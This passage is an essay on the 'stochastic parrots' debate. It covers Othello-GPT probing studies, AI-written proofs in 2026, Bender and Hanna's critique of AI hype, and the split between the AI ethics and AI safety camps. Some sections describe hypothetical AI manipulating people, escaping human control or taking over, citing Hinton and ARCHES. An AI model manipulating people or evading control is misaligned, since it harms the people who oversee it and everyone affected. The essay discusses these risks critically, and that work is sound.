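In the best-known attempt to look inside a model, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The model had a vocabulary of 60 items, one for each square a player can move to. It received only lists of moves such as A4, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. The moves in the main dataset were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the model had no strategy to copy.

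The Othello model almost always predicted legal moves, even when the researchers left every game with one of the four possible openings out of its training data, so it had not simply memorised games. They then trained a smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was right about 98% of the time. Finally, they altered that activity to represent one disc as having changed colour. The model's predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could produce. This last step matters most because a probe alone might find information that the model doesn't use.

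Neel Nanda and colleagues re-examined the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that it used a much simpler code, tracking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned similar board features, which could be matched to the board without labelled examples with up to 99% accuracy.

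Bender and Koller had already allowed that a model could learn hidden structure, such as grammar, from form alone, but they denied that such structure was meaning. Nothing in Othello-GPT connects its internal board to physical discs. Othello is also an easy case because the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas a news story leaves out nearly everything about the world. But the experiment shows that training on sequences alone can produce a working model of what they describe. Bender and colleagues had inferred from the training data that this could not happen.

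Later work has found something similar in a commercial chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento". A model that relied only on how often "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together would not behave this way. However, the method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

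### The proofs of 2026

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in California. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that sensible output may look like reasoning but only shows how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck thought language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reported the same month that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm of another refutation with no human input.

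These proofs refute Bender's claim in the debate. Many earlier papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a program that could only echo them would have been more likely to repeat it than to disprove it. The coherence of a Lean proof also doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation, because a proof checker doesn't imagine an author or give the text the benefit of the doubt, as A did with the octopus.

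The models' results in mathematics don't refute the octopus argument. A computer can check a formal proof without knowing what any symbol refers to, so mathematics is the field where a system that learns only form should do best. The leading companies also train their models on much more than text prediction, including human ratings and problems with checkable answers, and Bender and Koller never claimed that a system trained this way could learn no meaning. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses this point against the sceptics, arguing that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described raw text predictors, which are nothing like today's models.

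In *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a critic separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". According to the critic, the claim that models only track which words follow which is dead, and the claim that their reasoning is a brittle imitation is dying. The claim that survives best is a social one, that taking part in language requires being able to answer for what one says. No proof can refute this claim, but it concerns the standing people give to machines rather than what machines can do. One commenter replied that the parrots paper never treated modern models as simple word-to-word chains, and that the list omits the link between words and things, which is the point of the bear example.

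### Description or hypothesis

Restating her position in May 2026, Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them. She allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a thin sense.

"Stochastic parrot" is a mostly fair description of how GPT-3 worked, though "haphazardly" was always a poor word for a program that could write coherent paragraphs. Later achievements don't change how the program was built. But Bender and her co-authors also inferred that the output of such programs could not reflect any model of the world, and that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". The hypothesis about arithmetic was wrong, and the one about world models no longer looks tenable. Anyone who defends the phrase as only a description has to give up both hypotheses.

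Bender's concession about images is less of a retreat, since it follows from what she and Koller wrote in 2020, but it now applies to the leading chatbots because they accept images. Her remaining objection has to be that linking words to pictures isn't the same as grasping what a speaker wants. Under the 2020 definition, though, a listener only has to retrieve the speaker's intent and doesn't need intents of its own. A chatbot that correctly takes "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window seems to do that, at least by any outward test. Bender could also require something inward, such as a mind that shares a situation with the speaker, but then her conclusion would rest on the definition instead of the octopus thought experiment that was supposed to support it.

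Her co-author Mitchell (2026) narrowed the claim in another way. *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* distinguishes language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and applies the metaphor only to the models. Mitchell wrote that the metaphor was meant to name a logical error, inferring intelligence from fluent language. That inference is an error, but the case for understanding now rests on checked proofs and experiments that alter models' internal states, not on fluency.

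### Search engines and the word "AI"

Bender's practical lesson is the title of a 2024 talk, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. She and the information scientist Chirag Shah had made the case in 2022 in *Situating Search*, a reply to Google researchers who had proposed replacing the search index with a language model that answers like an expert.

They object to using language models for search partly because the models can invent facts, but they would still object if every answer were true. People often search to work out what their question is, to compare sources and to learn who disagrees with whom. Bender's usual example is a medical query that returns results from a university hospital, a commercial health site, a television doctor and a patient forum. The searcher can judge each result by its source and may find company in the forum, whereas a chatbot blends them all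 into one confident paragraph.

Chatbots that search the web and link to their sources have weakened the objection about invented facts but not removed it. They do less to address the other objection, because a link helps only readers who follow it.

Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", which she calls a marketing term that John McCarthy coined for a grant proposal in 1955. She prefers "automation" or "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender, Costello and colleagues' *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview about the metaphor, discusses how careless human-like wording can hide harms and let people escape responsibility. If a newspaper writes that a chatbot "lied", for example, readers may forget the company that released it. However, her alternatives are hardly neutral, since "extruding" suggests that nothing in the text could be worth having, which is itself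 in dispute.

### *The AI Con*

Since 2022 Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google for DAIR, have presented the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They named it after a television show whose characters mock bad films, and they use it to mock AI papers and press releases. They published their book *The AI Con* in May 2025.

The "con" in Bender and Hanna's title refers to several deceptions. Because of the way people read, a chatbot that predicts text seems to have a mind. Companies then use the label "AI" for unrelated products, from face matching to software that screens families for child welfare agencies, so that these seem to have minds too. Bender and Hanna write that "AI is always people," but companies hide the workers behind their products.

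They advise readers to ask questions, to refuse and to laugh, a method they call "ridicule as praxis". Bender listed the questions again in her February lecture: what goes into the system and what comes out, whether the input contains enough information for an accurate output, how the makers treated their data workers, and who benefits if everyone assumes that the output is right. These are good questions to ask about any product, even if it works. The advice to refuse has since become firmer, and in August 2026 Bender (2026) promoted an issue of the podcast's newsletter on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to "AI".

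Tyler Austin Harper drew on the book approvingly in The Atlantic in June 2025. He wrote that calling AI a con means only that the technology isn't what its developers are selling, not that it is useless or unremarkable. The Argument published a reply in 2026 saying that Harper's arguments had left the public "wildly less equipped" to understand what was happening in AI.

Some of Bender's allies would rather not argue about whether the models are useful. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, write that the issue is how the models work and whom they harm, not whether they work. *On Flocks*, in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, likewise says that serious critics never depended on the models being useless. Its writer had stopped using the parrot metaphor for AI agents, partly because people stop listening when they hear it. Bender answered that the hostility to the phrase was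 "not unrelated to misogyny" and asked the writer to consider the privilege of being able to walk away.

In 2023, Bender told hospital staff that there were almost no appropriate uses for text generators, and in the 2025 debate she called synthetic text "worse than nothing" in education, health care and law. Her 2023 criteria have held up better than her conclusion. She would accept synthetic text if, among other conditions, someone could vet its content thoroughly and efficiently. Mathematics and software meet that condition because a computer can do much of the vetting, and language models' 2026 record is strongest in those fields. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Medicine and law have no such checker, so her warning applies more strongly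 there.

Bender and Hanna also predicted in a December 2025 WIRED article that the productivity gains from AI would prove to be an illusion. That prediction has held up better than those about what the models can do. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of such gains in the American economy "debatable and not large".

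## Why the school puts present harms before extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, cited the parrots paper in support of a cause that its authors rejected. The citation appeared in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered almost 32,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

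The institute belongs to the field of AI safety, whose researchers try to keep increasingly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues belong to AI ethics, which deals with harms that AI does now, including discrimination, poor treatment of workers and violations of privacy.

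The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories couldn't agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

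A footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots" next to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The citation was careless, because "Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models understand anything.

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the letter calling for a pause with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on DAIR's website. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that alarmism about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". Rather than a pause, the four authors wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also wanted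 a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

The four authors complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This was partly unfair, because the letter warned of machines flooding information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line they endorsed. But it did not mention data workers or the people whose writing and pictures were used to train the models. Both sides wanted watermarks and liability, so they disagreed more about why AI should be regulated than about what the rules should be.

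Mitchell also raised a practical problem, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

### Hinton's warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in early May 2023 to speak freely about AI. According to Korn, he told CNN that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us". A day later, as O'Brien (2023) reports in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, he told a conference that such systems would learn from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli how to manipulate people. He said they would not need to pull levers themselves if they could get people to do it. He had no simple solution and wasn't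 sure there was one.

When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru, he said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over. Mitchell, who was already angry with him, told O'Brien that he had said nothing during his years of influence at Google, even after Gebru's dismissal, and was now skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about something further off.

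Hinton defended himself in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking of the dangers but said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

The article's headline reflects the way much of the press came to tell the story. The article profiles Gebru, Buolamwini and other women, including Safiya Noble, who had studied racism in search results, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter. They warned about AI years before Hinton and got less attention, but their warnings were about different problems from his. Someone who was right early about biased training data could still be right or wrong about whether machines could escape human control. Bostrom and others had also described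 that danger long before 2023.

Chowdhury said the priorities differ because people who fear extinction are mostly rich, white or male enough to avoid the harms of inequality, so they look for larger problems. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't fit Bengio well, since he had spent years warning about job losses, automated weapons and biased datasets before he signed the pause letter.

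### Whether extinction takes attention from other harms

Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that the real threats from AI were wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers out of wages, not its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The journal Nature similarly urged people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Gebru heard a cruder version of this argument from Musk in 2015. She told Duran that when she asked him why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk, he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

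The principle is a good reason to study extinction, but it can't determine how much money or attention the subject should get. Taken alone, it would rank any sufficiently terrible story above every documented harm. The school can therefore reasonably ask people who predict extinction for evidence of how probable it is, as well as how bad it would be. But this does not mean that studying extinction takes money or attention away from other problems.

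In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with opening lines, either about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

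Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In every group of the last and largest experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

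One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which reading about catastrophe lowered the impact people expected from present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect did not appear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new participants. In the first experiment, the same kind of headlines had made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harm.

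This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and Hanna and Bender were at least as concerned about what governments and companies do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers' time and foundations' budgets are limited, unlike survey participants' concern.

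The record of governments is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 focused mainly on the most advanced models, and more than 100 civil society organisations and experts said it was a missed opportunity because it neglected workers and communities. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the testing of powerful models. These two cases don't show what either government would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

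Safety campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. They found that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Whether fear helps the companies

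In May 2023 more than 350 executives and researchers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Gebru sees this as advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is immensely powerful and that its own people are the right ones to control it.

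She repeated the argument in an October interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She said technology leaders market faulty and unreliable systems as "superintelligent" instead of discussing their flaws, and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days before the interview, Amodei, Musk and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

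Musk's actions also support her argument. He signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The argument that warnings of extinction are only a way to get weak regulation works much less well against safety advocates outside the companies. The pause letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and for liability, which Gebru says the executives want to avoid. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. In 2024 the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement on extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.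 The governor vetoed the bill after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though the companies should have been on the campaigners' side if both wanted only weak regulation.

Binding rules can still favour large companies. The institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice proposed licences for AI in October 2023, and Google can afford lawyers and audits that a small competitor can't. At least where safety advocates are concerned, this is a more serious worry about regulatory capture than self-regulation is, but it is an argument about how to write the law.

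Gebru's account of motives is also hard to test. In November she told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the rhetoric before selling shares to the public, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell. Because her explanation fits both decisions, neither is much evidence for it. Even proving the motive wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from talking about a real danger.

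### TESCREAL

Gebru's most ambitious argument concerns why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most intellectual tasks. She made it with the philosopher Émile Torres, a former believer in some of the ideas they criticise. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials make up the acronym:

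- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: an early form of transhumanism that looks forward to unlimited growth and new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism: machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world.
- Cosmism: humanity's descendants should spread through space and remake it.
- Rationalism: here, the community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.
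- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and the next three ideologies variations on it. Transhumanism also links the bundle to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was later president of the British Eugenics Society.

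According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres count the bundle as part of a second wave of eugenics. The first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the 19th century, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Gebru and Torres point to the bundle's descent from transhumanism, its visions of paradise and apocalypse, its preoccupation with IQ, racist statements by some of its leading figures, and the tens of billions of dollars that billionaires have given to its causes. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know about them.

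In their account, the hope that AGI could bring paradise and the fear that it could bring apocalypse both give believers a reason to build it before somebody less careful does. Other critics continue to develop the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these movements hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

Ozy Brennan objects that the acronym TESCREAL puts opponents in the same camp. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions an outsider might miss, for example that AI will decide the course of the future. But Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, and nobody would attribute one party's policies to the other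 on that basis. *Against TESCREALISM* makes the point with a parody in which a critic condemns democracy by inventing a category called "Demotism" that also contains fascism and communism.

Brennan also doubts that philosophy explains much of the dispute, which can come from a disagreement about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years can want to prevent it without caring about trillions of future people, because most people now alive would be killed. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will worry about climate change instead.

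The ancestry of an idea does not settle whether it is true, either. Galton developed the statistical concept of correlation, and researchers now use it to expose discrimination. Gebru and Torres also say that racist attitudes are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, but they mostly quote prominent individuals, which cannot show how common the attitudes are. Their evidence about money is stronger. A few rich donors paid for much of the early work on existential risk, and the Musk Foundation was a major funder of the Future of Life Institute.

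The paper's best argument, which doesn't rely on history, is that engineers test a product against its intended use, and a system meant to do everything has none. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", such as a program that does one kind of translation, and to write safety procedures for each. This extends the idea behind model cards, which list what a model is for. It would also rule out the general models that now do mathematics and write software as well as hold conversations, which would be a large loss. But testers can't foresee everything people will do with those models, and many safety researchers share this worry.

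### Danger without understanding

Bender's reason for dismissing existential risk comes from the octopus thought experiment. In testimony to the US House science committee, Bender argued that people who overlook how much meaning they read into a machine's output can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios", such as an AI that becomes sentient and turns on its makers.

Safety researchers mostly reply that their concern never depended on sentience. Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that an AI system could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. The danger depends on what the system can do, what people connect it to, and whether they can stop it. A program that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether it understands the word "electricity" or only manipulates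 the symbols.

In 2026, for example, Claude found and fixed bugs in some open-source libraries before proving those libraries secure. An attacker could use the same skill to find and exploit bugs, and the victims would be harmed whether or not the program understood what it had found.

An AI system that can find bugs is still a long way from being able to cause extinction, and we can't judge from this ability how likely the worst outcomes are. But the ability does make "it's only a stochastic parrot" a poor reason not to worry. Bender and her colleagues should find this easy to accept, since their paper was about the dangers of systems they thought understood nothing.

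### Where the two camps meet

Mitchell has gone furthest in this direction. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own. They ranked systems by how much control the user gives up, from programs whose model has no influence on what the program does next to agents that write and run new code without human constraints. They argued that the risks to people grow at each step because the system acts on errors that a person might have caught.

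Mitchell and her co-authors take their example from the Cold War. In 1980 American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. A safety researcher could have chosen the same example. Mitchell and her co-authors needed to assume only that someone might have let the computers act, not that the computers had goals or a mind.

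Torres's position is also close to that of some people the acronym is used to condemn. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, well beyond the six months proposed in the pause letter. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute published a declaration in March 2026 that warns of AI concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Three years earlier, Gebru and her co-authors had accused the institute of neglecting that subject.

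Some researchers argue that present harms and existential risks are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, describes ways existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine from an accumulation of smaller harms that weakens societies until they can't recover from a shock. If disinformation can contribute to a collapse, a person working on it doesn't have to choose between present harms and existential risks. But the connection is weaker for a wrongful arrest or a data worker's trauma, which deserve attention even if they never threaten anyone else.

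AI safety and AI ethics researchers still work largely apart. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the two, so losing a few people would cut much of the contact. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure, since people can read and use work by researchers they would never write with.

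*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) tried to bring the camps together by listing the complaints each makes about the other. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature on AI safety and found that much of it concerns ordinary problems with current systems, such as models that fail on unusual inputs or that nobody can interpret. They want a definition of the field that doesn't require anyone to believe in existential risk.

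Mitchell's work on agents would easily fit that definition. Gebru is less likely to accept an invitation from people who think AGI is possible and want to make it safe, because she objects to the attempt to build it. She told Duran in November 2026 that she felt as if she were in a zombie apocalypse, trying to tell who had not yet been bitten by the story of the machine god.
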